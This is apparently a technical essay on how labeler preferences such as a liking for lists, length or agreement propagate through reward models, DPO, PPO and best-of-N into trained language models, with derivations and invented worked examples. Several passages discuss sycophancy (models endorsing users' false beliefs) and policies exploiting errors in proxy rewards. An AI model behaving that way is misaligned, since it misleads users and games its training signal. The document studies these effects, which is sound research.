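# Experimental designs for tracing a labeler bias into the trained policy

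## How a labeler's preference reaches a trained model

To build a chat model, developers first train a network to predict text from a very large corpus, then train it further to answer questions usefully. Much of that further training uses preference labels, which are judgements about which of two answers to the same prompt is better. The labeler who makes these judgements may be a person, another language model, or a fixed rule such as "prefer the answer that passes the tests".

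Labelers' preferences depend on more than the quality of an answer. Some labelers favor long answers or bulleted lists, and some favor agreement with whatever the user already believes. Lambert (2026) warns in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that such biases pass easily from the data to the final model. OpenAI's released models, for example, picked up a habit of mentioning goblins this way. It is harder to say how much of a given preference gets through. The trained policy, which is the model that comes out of training (a policy assigns a probability to every possible answer), may show the preference more weakly than the labels did, or much more strongly. It may also show something that looks like the preference but has another cause. Explaining these outcomes requires following the labels through training.

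### From prompts to a reward

Training on preferences begins with a model that can already follow instructions, called the start policy. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard procedure, in which the start policy writes two answers to each prompt and a human labeler marks the better one. This produces a dataset of prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern, used about 33,000 prompts at this step. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used around a million pairs. In most popular open datasets, a strong language model now judges the answers instead of a human.

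A pair of answers with a mark on one of them is not yet something a training algorithm can maximize. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and assumes that the labeler's choice depends only on the difference between two scores:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

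When two answers have equal scores, the labeler is equally likely to pick either. With a one-point lead, the labeler picks the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time, and with a two-point lead, about 88%. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with another.

Developers estimate the scores by training a reward model, typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number per answer. Training minimizes $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$ over the dataset, where $y_c$ is the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one. This loss doesn't include the labeler's reasons for choosing, so anything in the text that helps predict the choice can raise the score.

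### Optimizing against the reward

Reinforcement learning then changes the policy so that its answers score higher. Since the reward model is only a stand-in for what people want, and a poor one on text unlike its training data, developers usually charge the policy for moving away from its start:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}}\big)$$

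The KL divergence is the average, over the new policy's own answers, of the log of the ratio between their new and old probabilities. The KL coefficient $\beta$ sets the price. A large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to its start and a small one gives the optimizer more room. The objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues use as their starting point:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

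$Z(x)$ only rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. On this account, training reweights answers that the start policy could already have written. If two answers were equally likely at the start and their rewards differ by one point, the higher-scoring answer ends up about 2.7 times as likely as the other at $\beta = 1$, and about 22,000 times as likely at $\beta = 0.1$, with the same labels and reward model.

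Practical algorithms only approximate this solution. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) lets the policy write answers, scores them, and works out an advantage $A$ for each step: how much better things went than a second network, the value function, had predicted. It then maximizes

$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

where $\rho$ is the ratio between the new probability of what the policy wrote and the probability at the time of writing. The clipping removes any incentive to push that ratio far from 1 in a single update. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does without the value function. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each with the rest:

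$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Dividing by the standard deviation could amplify small biases. When all the answers to a prompt score nearly alike, the standard deviation is tiny, so a slight reward for lists could push the policy as hard on that prompt as a large difference in quality does on others. Some variants omit the division. Lambert reports that many recent recipes for reasoning models also drop the KL penalty, partly because their rewards come from checkable answers and are harder to exploit.

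Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turned the exact solution around, so that it expresses the reward in terms of the policy, and put the result into the Bradley–Terry formula. The awkward term $Z(x)$ cancels, because both answers share a prompt, and what remains is a loss that one can compute directly from the labeled pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

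DPO still has an implicit reward, equal to $\beta$ times the log of how much more likely an answer has become. The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' rewards. In practice, DPO often lowers the probability of both answers, the rejected one by more, and some of the freed probability may go to kinds of answers that appear nowhere in the data. Lambert adds that nobody quite knows how much this matters, but it does mean that we can't infer the trained policy's habits from the chosen answers alone.

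Best-of-N leaves the model's weights alone. One draws $N$ answers from the start policy, scores them all, and keeps the winner:

$$y^* = \arg\max_{i \in \{1,\dots,N\}} r(x, y_i)$$

Best-of-$N$ sampling draws $N$ answers from the starting policy and keeps the one with the highest reward. Ties aside, this multiplies the probability of an answer $y$ by $N\,U(y)^{N-1}$, where $U(y)$ is the share of the starting policy's answers that score no higher than $y$. With $N = 4$, an answer of median reward becomes half as likely as before, and the best answers become four times as likely. Only the ranking matters, so even a tiny bonus for lists decides between answers that otherwise score the same. Rejection sampling also fine-tunes the model on the selected answers.

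### Offline and online training

The original form of DPO is offline, meaning that its preference pairs are fixed before training begins. PPO and GRPO are online, meaning that the policy keeps writing new answers during training and the reward model scores them. Intermediate settings are also possible. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) updated the model that writes the answers once every $s$ training steps, so that $s = 1$ is fully online and $s = \infty$ is fully offline. They started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and measured how often a judge model preferred its answers to a baseline's, correcting for length. Offline DPO raised this win rate from 27% to 53%, and online DPO raised it to 83%. DPO with an update every ten steps reached 82%, and online GRPO reached 75%. Using fresh answers evidently mattered more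 than the choice between DPO and GRPO.

That comparison still leaves some doubt about what "online" contributes, since a run that does better may simply have moved further from the starting policy. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) used one loss function for both, changed only where the answers came from, and compared policies at the same KL divergence from the start. Online training generally did better at equal divergence. In both regimes, quality first rose and then fell as the policy moved away, because the optimizer had begun to exploit errors in its proxy.

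A labeler bias may create a loop in online training. If the reward model favours lists and the policy writes more of them, the reward model has to score answers that look less and less like those the labeler saw. *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference tuning across languages, attributes its results on Danish tasks to such a loop. Offline DPO gained about 0.6 over the baseline there, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 of it. On this view, offline training avoids the loop because it uses the reward model only once, as a fixed labeler. The explanation is plausible, but the scores do not establish it. Lanchantin and colleagues also trained against a separate reward model, and online training clearly outperformed offline training.

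### Labeler bias and label–feature association

A feature is any measurable property of an answer, such as its length or whether it contains a list. Labeler bias is the effect of a feature on the labeler's choice when the two answers are otherwise equal. Label–feature association is how often chosen answers have the feature compared with rejected ones, whatever the reason. People often mistake the association for the bias because the association is what they can count in a dataset.

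Suppose a starting policy uses lists in 20% of its answers, and a labeler picks the list answer in 60% of the pairs where only one answer has a list. This association alone doesn't show whether the labeler likes lists.

A labeler who ignores formatting and judges only whether an answer is correct can still produce labels that favour lists. This happens if the start policy tends to write lists on material it handles well, because the correct answer in a pair will then more often be the one with the list. Conversely, a labeler who dislikes lists may leave no association between lists and labels in the data if lists appear in better answers often enough to offset the dislike.

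Length is the familiar real example. Chosen answers in preference datasets are longer than rejected ones, but *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that people often want detail, which takes space, and that users sometimes explicitly ask for a long answer. Apparently, not all of the association is bias, because suppressing it makes preference predictions worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work by Bu and colleagues in which two methods of suppressing the link between length and reward lowered overall accuracy at predicting preferences and more than doubled failures on prompts where length did matter to the labelers.

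Other associations come from who is asking. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) gives the example of medical experts who ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and also like jargon. When their labels are pooled with everyone else's, jargon looks like a property of good answers in general. Some datasets produce associations without any judgement of the text. The developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 took their chosen answers from a 32-billion-parameter model and their rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter sibling. The label depends on which model wrote the answer, so every consistent difference between the two models' answers becomes associated with being chosen.

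*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) sorts the attributes of an answer into causal ones, such as factuality, which determine its quality, and spurious ones, such as formatting, which only correlate with preference. This sorting has to depend on the prompt, since a numbered list surely improves assembly instructions but is useless in a letter of condolence. The training algorithm does not separate the two kinds of attribute. According to *Selective Tie Learning* (2026), Moya and colleagues (2026) traced DPO's reliance on a spurious feature to two sources, an average bias towards the feature and a correlation between the feature and real quality. Either source can teach the policy to write lists.

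### Where a feature's frequency can change

The labels are the obvious place to look for a labeler's bias toward a feature, but they also reflect any differences in quality that happened to accompany that feature in the pairs the labeler compared.

Fitting the reward model can then give an easily detected feature more weight than the labeler gave it. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) examined reward models example by example and found that they had trouble learning most of the data. Their confident predictions, including the wrong ones, favored the longer answer. This bias remained after attempts to balance the data for length.

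Optimization can then amplify the preference. The factor of 22,000 above came from $\beta$ alone, and increasing $N$ in best-of-N has an effect in the same direction. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) for the finding that reinforcement learning greatly amplified a slight skew towards length in the preference data.

The start policy is the easiest to forget. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how a feature's rate shifts under the exact solution given earlier. For a feature that an answer either has or lacks, and for weak optimization, the shift on a given prompt is roughly

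$$\frac{1}{\beta}\; p\,(1-p)\,\big(\bar r_{\text{with}} - \bar r_{\text{without}}\big)$$

where $p$ is the start policy's rate of using the feature and the two averages are the rewards of its own answers with and without it. (Their paper uses $\beta$ for the inverse of the coefficient here.) If the start policy almost never uses the feature, or almost always does, little can happen. And the averages include everything that accompanies the feature in the start policy's writing. A reward for correctness and nothing else will still raise the rate of lists if that policy's list answers are more often correct. Under strong optimization the formula fails, and a few rare answers with extreme rewards can even reverse the direction of the shift.

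Suppose a model writes more lists after training than before. The labeler may have liked lists, or may have liked correct answers, which the start policy wrote as lists. The reward model may have learned to use lists as an easy cue, or a small $\beta$ may have amplified a very weak preference. Each of these would produce the same rise, and a before-and-after comparison yields a single number, which can't distinguish them. Finding no rise would be just as ambiguous, since a bias towards lists and a link between lists and poor answers can cancel.

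Most of the evidence on sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's false belief, "does not cleanly disentangle causes", according to Shapira and colleagues. The same criticism applies to one of their own results, that a model trained with PPO was more sycophantic than the checkpoint before it. Their best-of-N test is more informative. They split the prompts by whether the reward model, on average, scored agreement with the user's mistake above correction, then raised $N$ while keeping the start policy and the reward model fixed. Sycophancy increased on the prompts where agreement scored higher and decreased on the others.

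## What counts as copying and what counts as amplification

The invented model from earlier wrote lists in 20% of its answers before preference training. Its labeler picked the list in 60% of mixed pairs, meaning pairs in which only one answer has a list. If the model writes lists in 27.3% of its answers after training, did it copy the labeler's preference or amplify it?

The policy shift, which is the change in a feature's rate between the start policy and the trained policy, is 7.3 percentage points. Whether this is copying or amplification depends on how large a shift the labels would justify. From here on, copying means a policy shift no larger than a stated benchmark derived from the labels, and amplification means a larger one. There are decent arguments for several benchmarks, but this model's shift counts as copying under some and amplification under others.

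### A benchmark from image classification

Research on bias amplification grew up around image classifiers, where a benchmark is easy to find. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, trained a system to name the activity in a photograph and the person performing it. For each activity they computed the share of images with a man in the main role:

$$b(\text{activity}, \text{man}) = \frac{c(\text{activity}, \text{man})}{c(\text{activity}, \text{man}) + c(\text{activity}, \text{woman})}$$

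Here $c$ counts images. They computed this score once from the training labels and once from the system's predictions on new images. Men were the cooks in 33% of the training images of cooking but only 16% of the predictions. Across activities, the share of whichever gender was more common in training was about five percentage points higher in the predictions, on average.

The training ratio is a sensible benchmark here because every photograph has a correct label. New images from the same source should have the same ratio, so a classifier that made no mistakes would not amplify it.

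The 2017 metric could, however, get the direction of a bias wrong. *Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) reanalyzed predictions from the 2017 work and found that 56% of the people pictured with ovens were men, so the metric classified ovens as a male object. But men made up about 71% of the people in the dataset, which means ovens were associated with women. When the model exaggerated that association, the metric recorded a reduction in bias. The model also predicted "man" too often overall, in 75.6% of images. Adjusting the decision threshold to correct this reduced measured amplification from 0.040 to 0.001, which showed that most of the apparent amplification of gender stereotypes had come from the overprediction of men.

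Wang and Russakovsky's replacement metric takes base rates into account and separates errors about the activity from errors about the person. But it still needs a correct ratio for comparison, and sentence completion doesn't have one. They had a language model fill in pronouns for various occupations and scored the same outputs against several benchmarks. Amplification was 0.137 against an equal split between "he" and "she", 0.037 against the counts in Wikipedia, and −0.125 against US labor statistics.

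Later metrics have fixed other problems. *DPA* (2024) points out that measures based on co-occurrence fail when the training data are balanced, because there is no recorded imbalance to amplify. In its survey, *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (2025) describes a metric for image generators that compares the percentage bias in generated samples with that in training samples. The nearest equivalent for preference training is to compare the trained policy with the chosen answers.

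### What the chosen answers contain

Suppose that the invented start policy has the same 20% rate on every prompt and draws the two answers in a pair independently. Then 4% of pairs contain two lists, 64% contain none, and 32% are mixed. The labeler picks the list in 60% of the mixed pairs, so the share of chosen answers with a list is

$$0.04 + 0.32 \times 0.6 = 0.232$$

This 23.2% is the imitation benchmark, the rate at which a model trained perfectly by plain supervised learning on the chosen answers would write lists.

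The imitation benchmark is $p + p(1-p)(2q-1)$, where $p$ is the start rate and $q$ is the share of mixed pairs in which the labeler picks the feature. Even a labeler who always picked the list would raise the share only from 20% to 36%, because 64% of the pairs contain no list.

### What the training objective implies

Preference training usually aims at something other than imitation. The previous section gave the exact solution to its KL-penalized objective without proof. Rafailov and colleagues derive it by rewriting the objective until only one term depends on the policy. For a fixed prompt, the objective is

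$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y)}\right] = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The denominator on the right is nearly a probability distribution, except that it doesn't sum to one. Let $Z$ be its sum and let $\pi^*(y) = \pi_{\text{start}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$. The objective then becomes

$$\beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

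$Z$ does not depend on the trained policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best possible policy is $\pi^*$. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier and describes the result as an exponential tilt of the base policy.

Now suppose that nothing except the list affects the labels. The labeler picks the list with the same probability in every mixed pair and flips a coin in all the others. The label tilt is the log-odds of picking the answer with the feature in a mixed pair:

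$$t = \log \frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.405$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, log-odds are differences in score. A reward model that fits these labels exactly therefore gives every list answer 0.405 more than every other answer. All the list answers gain by the same factor $e^{t/\beta}$, so their proportions among themselves stay as they were. Adding up the list answers, adding up the rest, and dividing one sum by the other gives

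$$\log \frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = \log \frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{t}{\beta}$$

where $p^*$ is the rate of lists under the optimal policy. In words, the policy's log-odds are the start policy's log-odds plus the label tilt divided by $\beta$.

The invented start policy has odds of 0.25 of producing a list. At $\beta = 1$ the odds rise by a factor of 1.5, to 0.375, which is a rate of 27.3%. At $\beta = 0.1$ they rise by a factor of $1.5^{10}$, about 58, and the rate becomes 93.5%. The labels, reward and start policy are the same in both cases.

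Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, use the same arithmetic to work out what would happen if stressful working conditions changed labelers' judgements. In one example, strain affects a fifth of the labels and moves those labels by 15 percentage points. An even choice becomes 53 to 47, and the reward difference grows by about 0.12. They compare the optimal policies trained with and without this distortion, so the start policy cancels out. The odds between the two answers differ across these policies by a factor of $e^{0.12/\beta}$, which is 1.13 at $\beta = 1$ and 3.3 at $\beta = 0.1$. Their inputs are illustrative guesses, and nobody has yet measured such a shift in real preference labeling.

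The log-odds identity holds for each prompt separately but can fail for rates averaged over prompts, so a single overall starting rate is not enough to compute this benchmark. For example, a model with an overall rate of 20% might always write lists on a fifth of its prompts and never on the others. It would produce no mixed pairs, and no value of $\beta$ would change its rate. In a less extreme hypothetical case, the model starts at 38% on half the prompts and 2% on the other half. The average is still 20%, but at $\beta = 0.1$ the optimal policy reaches about 76% instead of 93.5%.

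### What speaks for each benchmark

The strictest benchmark is the start policy. Shapira and colleagues call any rise above it "amplification". This is reasonable for sycophancy, since nobody wants a model to endorse more falsehoods than it did before. But as a general definition it leaves no room for copying, because any preference that reaches the policy counts as amplified.

The imitation benchmark is easy to explain, doesn't depend on $\beta$, and matches what most people would mean by a model that reflects its data. But it ignores the rejected answers, which are half of what the labeler saw, and it depends heavily on who wrote the pairs. If different models had supplied the answers, the chosen set would reflect those models' habits, and the 23.2% would change even if the labeler didn't.

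The size of the shift that the imitation baseline allows is also somewhat arbitrary. When the tilt is weak, $2q - 1$ is about $t/2$, so imitation moves the rate by roughly $p(1-p)\,t/2$. The optimal policy at $\beta = 2$ moves it by the same amount. Almost any run with $\beta$ well below 2 will therefore count as amplification relative to imitation, even if every part of the run works as designed.

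The optimum at the run's own $\beta$ avoids this problem. If a real policy shows more of the bias than this optimum does, something other than the labels and the stated objective must have contributed, perhaps an error in the reward model or a quirk of the optimizer. This is the most informative comparison for an experimenter who wants to locate a fault. However, it counts a policy with lists in 93.5% of its answers as a faithful copy of a labeler who preferred them 60% of the time, and a user of that model would be unlikely to agree.

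This benchmark also depends on the scale of the rewards. Only the ratio $r/\beta$ affects the optimum, so doubling the rewards has the same effect as halving $\beta$. Developers who multiply their rewards by a factor before training need to divide $\beta$ by the same factor before using the identity with the original rewards.

With rewards in Bradley–Terry units, $\beta = 1$ is arguably a natural reference point, because the policy's odds then change by exactly the factor that describes the labeler's choices (1.5 in the invented example). Bayes' rule has the same form, multiplying prior odds by the strength of the evidence. This convention is convenient, but I know of no argument that requires it.

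### Preference matching

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, defend a much more generous benchmark. They want the model to give each answer in proportion to how strongly people prefer it. If 51% of labelers favor one answer and 49% the other, a model that simply maximizes reward always gives the first. A restaurant chain that asked such a model whether to add a vegan dish or a spicy meat dish would learn nothing about the size of the minority. Their preference-matching policy is

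$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{r(x,y')}}$$

For a prompt with just two possible answers, one with a list and one without, this policy would follow the invented labeler exactly and write the list 60% of the time. The optimal policy at $\beta = 1$ writes it 27.3% of the time, because it starts from 20%. That rate looked like amplification when compared with the chosen answers, but it is far below 60%.

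Xiao and colleagues call the discrepancy an algorithmic bias. At $\beta = 1$, the usual KL penalty gives the matching policy only if the start policy is uniform, and no language model is uniform. A perfect reward model wouldn't help, because the start policy enters through the penalty. Replacing the KL divergence with another from the same family wouldn't help either.

To find a penalty that does work, they add an unknown term $R(\pi)$ to the reward and ask when the matching policy becomes the optimum. The condition is that the derivative of $\pi R(\pi)$ equals $-\log \pi$ plus a constant. Integrating gives

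$$R(\pi) = -\log \pi + C_1 + \frac{C_2}{\pi}$$

The two constants do not affect which policy is best. The remaining term is an entropy bonus, which rewards spreading probability over many answers, and its coefficient is exactly one.

This works poorly on real text, because almost every possible string of words is nonsense and the bonus encourages the model to spread probability over all of them. Xiao and colleagues measured perplexity, which is high when text is improbable word by word. For OPT-1.3B, a small open model, perplexity was about 2,344 under pure preference matching and about 7 under standard training. They then applied the entropy bonus only to answers that had a reasonable probability under the starting policy. This version reduced the divergence between the model's pairwise preferences and the reward model's from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B, and from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B.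 In the Llama run, changing the penalty also more than doubled the average answer length, from 108 tokens to 254, even though the labels stayed the same.

They use "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which the start policy puts all the probability of a pair on one answer, so no finite reward can move it to the other. They sampled pairs of answers and found that the start policy's relative probabilities were often near 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were more evenly spread. They suspect differences in length are the cause, because a text's probability shrinks with every added word.

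We can conclude less about features from that result than it may seem. A model can use lists 20% of the time even though any two particular answers have very different probabilities, because the 20% is a sum over a vast number of individual answers. This also makes matching difficult to use as a benchmark. Under the matching formula, the rate of lists depends on how many acceptable answers exist with lists and how many without. The 60% figure holds only if the two numbers are equal, and I can't see how anyone would count them.

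Matching also suits some subjects better than others. Xiao and colleagues require it only for prompts that have no single correct answer. A model that endorses a false belief 40% of the time isn't useful, even if labelers endorse it at the same rate.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss of variety to a different part of the objective, the maximization of expected reward, and treats the KL penalty as only counteracting it. The log-odds identity is consistent with both explanations. The start policy's log-odds can be so extreme that the labels hardly matter, which is the case that concerns Xiao and colleagues, or $\beta$ can be so small that $t/\beta$ outweighs everything else.

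The invented policy at 27.3% receives these verdicts:

| Benchmark | Rate of lists it allows | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Start policy | 20% | amplification |
| Imitation of the chosen answers | 23.2% | amplification |
| Optimum at $\beta = 1$ | 27.3% | copying |
| Preference matching, two possible answers | 60% | copying, with a large shortfall |
| Optimum at $\beta = 0.1$ | 93.5% | copying, with a larger shortfall |

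### When answers differ in more than the feature

Real list answers differ in accuracy, tone and much else, so their rewards differ too. Shapira and colleagues derived the policy shift for this general case. The formulas below again replace their $\beta$ with its inverse to match the coefficient used here.

Let $f(y)$ be 1 if an answer has the feature and 0 otherwise. The average of $f$ under the optimal policy is its average under the start policy after weighting each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and dividing by $Z$. Subtracting the original average leaves a covariance:

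$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[f] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{start}}[f] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{start}}\big(f,\, e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{start}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}$$

So the feature becomes more common exactly when it correlates positively with the exponentiated reward among the start policy's answers. For a yes-or-no feature, the covariance is $p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)$, where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average values of $e^{r/\beta}$ for answers with and without the feature. In the invented example at $\beta = 1$, the feature's frequency rises by $0.16 \times 0.5 / 1.1$, or 7.3 percentage points, as before.

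Because of the factor $p(1-p)$, which also appeared in the weak-optimization formula, the rates of very rare and very common features barely change. With the same labeler and $\beta = 1$, a starting rate of 1% becomes 1.5%, and one of 95% becomes 96.6%. Shapira and colleagues give the example of a model that is confident of the facts whatever the user believes. It rarely agrees with a mistake, so training has little agreement to amplify.

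This protection is limited because the effect in log-odds is just as large at 1% as at 20%, and strong optimization can make it visible. At $\beta = 0.1$, the feature that began at 1% reaches 37%.

When optimization is weak, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$, so the shift is approximately the covariance between the feature and the reward itself, divided by $\beta$. For a yes-or-no feature, this reduces to the formula in the previous section, where the direction of the shift depends only on the reward gap, the difference in average reward between answers with and without the feature. In the invented example, the approximation gives 6.5 points at $\beta = 1$, close to the true 7.3. At $\beta = 0.05$, it predicts an impossible rise of 130 points.

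Strong optimization can cause the reversal because exponentiation gives enormous weight to the highest rewards. Shapira and colleagues prove this with a simple construction. To illustrate it with invented numbers, suppose every answer with a list has a reward of 1. Of the answers without lists, 99% have a reward of 0 and 1% have a reward of 3. Lists then have a much higher average reward. Starting from 20%, their rate rises to 36% at $\beta = 1$. It drops under 20% below about $\beta = 0.45$, and at $\beta = 0.1$ lists have practically vanished because nearly all answers are ones with a reward of 3. An experimenter who tested only one value of $\beta$ could therefore conclude either that this reward makes lists more common or that it makes them rarer.

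Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that keeps a feature from exceeding its start rate. Of the policies that meet this limit, they pick the one closest in KL divergence to the uncorrected optimum. They show that training reaches this policy if one subtracts $\beta \log(m_1/m_0)$ from the reward of every answer with the feature, provided that this quantity is positive. In the invented example, the penalty equals the label tilt, 0.405, at every value of $\beta$, so holding a model to the start-policy benchmark means removing all of the labeler's bias.

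### From labels to the reward gap

The reward gap has to come from the labels. Only mixed pairs compare the two kinds of answer directly, so Shapira and colleagues summarize the labels by the average log-odds over such pairs:

$$B = \mathbb{E}_{y_1, y_0}\left[\log \frac{P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_0)}{1 - P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_0)}\right]$$

Here $y_1$ is a random answer with the feature and $y_0$ is a random answer without it, both from the start policy. If the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model and the data are unlimited, each log-odds equals the difference between the two answers' rewards. Averaging these differences gives the difference between the average rewards, so $B$ equals the reward gap.

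For the invented labeler, $B$ equals the label tilt, 0.405, because every mixed pair has the same odds. When the odds differ between pairs, the average of the log-odds can have the opposite sign from the log-odds of the average. Suppose that 90% of list answers are ordinary and win 60% of their mixed pairs, while the other 10% are badly broken and win only 1%. The labeler still picks the list 54% of the time. But a 60% chance has log-odds of only +0.405, while a 1% chance has log-odds of −4.6, so the few lopsided losses outweigh the many narrow wins and $B$ comes to about −0.09.

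Shapira and colleagues prove that this can happen even if answers with the feature win at any rate below 100%. Their theorem is correct, but how much it matters in practice depends on $\beta$. In the example just given, weak optimization makes lists rarer, by about 0.03 percentage points at $\beta = 20$. Below roughly $\beta = 10$, lists become more common instead, reaching 25% at $\beta = 1$, because the broken lists can lose only the probability they started with while the ordinary ones keep gaining. A negative $B$ describes only the first small step away from the start policy.

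Near-certain choices cause a further difficulty because their log-odds are so sensitive to small changes in probability. A drop in the broken lists' chance of winning from 1% to 0.1% barely changes the overall percentage, but it moves their log-odds from −4.6 to −6.9. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) reports a related instability in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. When the model was fine-tuned on constructed datasets with very one-sided preferences, small changes in the data could move a learned preference from near 0 to near 1.

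$B$ no longer equals the reward gap if no set of scores can reproduce the labels. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers, where $a$ and $b$ have the feature and $c$ and $d$ do not. The labeler prefers $b$ to $d$ 98% of the time, $d$ to $c$ 94% of the time, and $c$ to $b$ 64% of the time. These preferences form a cycle, which no set of scores can reproduce. In this case $B$ is +0.32, but the best-fitting reward model has a gap of −0.07, so the reward favors the answers without the feature.

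They also give a bound on how bad this can get. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average error in the reward model's predicted choice probabilities on mixed pairs, and suppose that all the true and predicted probabilities lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. Then

$$\text{reward gap} \;\geq\; B - \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}$$

For the invented tilt of 0.405 and probabilities between 10% and 90%, the bound guarantees a positive gap if the average error is below about 3.6 percentage points, which is a demanding standard. With a larger error, the gap may still be positive, but the bound no longer guarantees it.

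### Idealizations behind the numbers

The calculations of the optimal rates above assume unlimited preference data, a reward model flexible enough to represent the labels, and an optimizer that finds the exact solution. No real training run can meet all of these conditions. Shapira and colleagues state these assumptions explicitly, and Xiao and colleagues adopt similar ones as working hypotheses.

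With limited data, the reward model may overweight an easily detected feature, such as a list. The fitted reward gap then exceeds the label tilt, and a policy that perfectly optimizes the fitted reward will overshoot a benchmark computed from the labels.

A well-specified reward is also doubtful because datasets pool choices from many labelers. Even if each labeler followed the Bradley–Terry model, the pooled choices generally would not, because an average of different logistic curves is generally not logistic.

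A run that stops early will usually fall short of the optimum, and an experimenter could mistake this for weak transmission of the bias. Small values of $\beta$ cause a less obvious problem. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers rewards that mark an answer only as valid or invalid, and a network that cannot represent the ideal policy exactly. As $\beta$ shrinks, even a slight advantage in reward outweighs any difference in closeness to the start policy among the policies the network can represent. One easy way to gain that advantage is to put nearly all the probability on a single valid answer, which a network can learn word by word.

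If preference training collapsed in this way, the log-odds identity would predict the result poorly. On each prompt, the policy would write a list almost always or almost never, depending on which answer it had collapsed to. The overall rate could be above or below the 93.5% that the formula gives at $\beta = 0.1$, and we could learn very little about the labeler from the difference.

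## Building a labeler whose bias is known

The benchmarks above require a numerical value for the labeler's bias, which real preference data do not contain. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) prove in *BA-DPO* that collecting more votes would not help. If the quality of every list answer were higher by some constant and every labeler's bias toward lists were lower by the same constant, the probability of every vote would stay the same. Votes can therefore show that one labeler likes lists more than another does, but not whether a preference shared by all labelers is a bias or lists are actually better.

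An experimenter who builds the labeler knows its bias in advance. They can compute the labels from a formula, flip some labels in an existing dataset, add pairs that differ only in the feature the bias depends on, or instruct or fine-tune a model judge to be biased. These methods differ in realism, side effects, and how precisely they control the amount of bias in the labels (the dose).

### Labels from a formula

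The easiest labeler to control is a short program that prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ with probability

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma\big(q_1 - q_2 + b\,(f_1 - f_2)\big)$$

Here $q$ is an answer's quality in Bradley–Terry units, $f$ is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 otherwise, and $b$ is the planted bias. When both answers have a list, or neither does, the last term is zero and the choice depends only on quality. When only one answer has a list and the two are equal in quality, the log-odds of picking the one with the list are $b$. The invented labeler's 60% therefore corresponds to $b = 0.405$, the label tilt calculated earlier.

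The labeler picks list answers at a different rate when the answers also differ in quality. If the list answers are half a point better, the same labeler picks them 71% of the time. If they are 0.405 points worse, the labeler picks them half the time and looks unbiased.

Variation in quality also changes the share, even if lists are neither better nor worse on average. Suppose that the list answer is two points better in half of the mixed pairs and two points worse in the other half:

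| $b$ | List picked, equal quality | List picked, quality differs by two points | Better answer picked, quality differs by two points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 88% |
| 0.405 | 60% | 54% | 87% |
| 1 | 73% | 61% | 84% |
| 2 | 88% | 74% | 74% |
| 5 | 99% | 98% | 52% |

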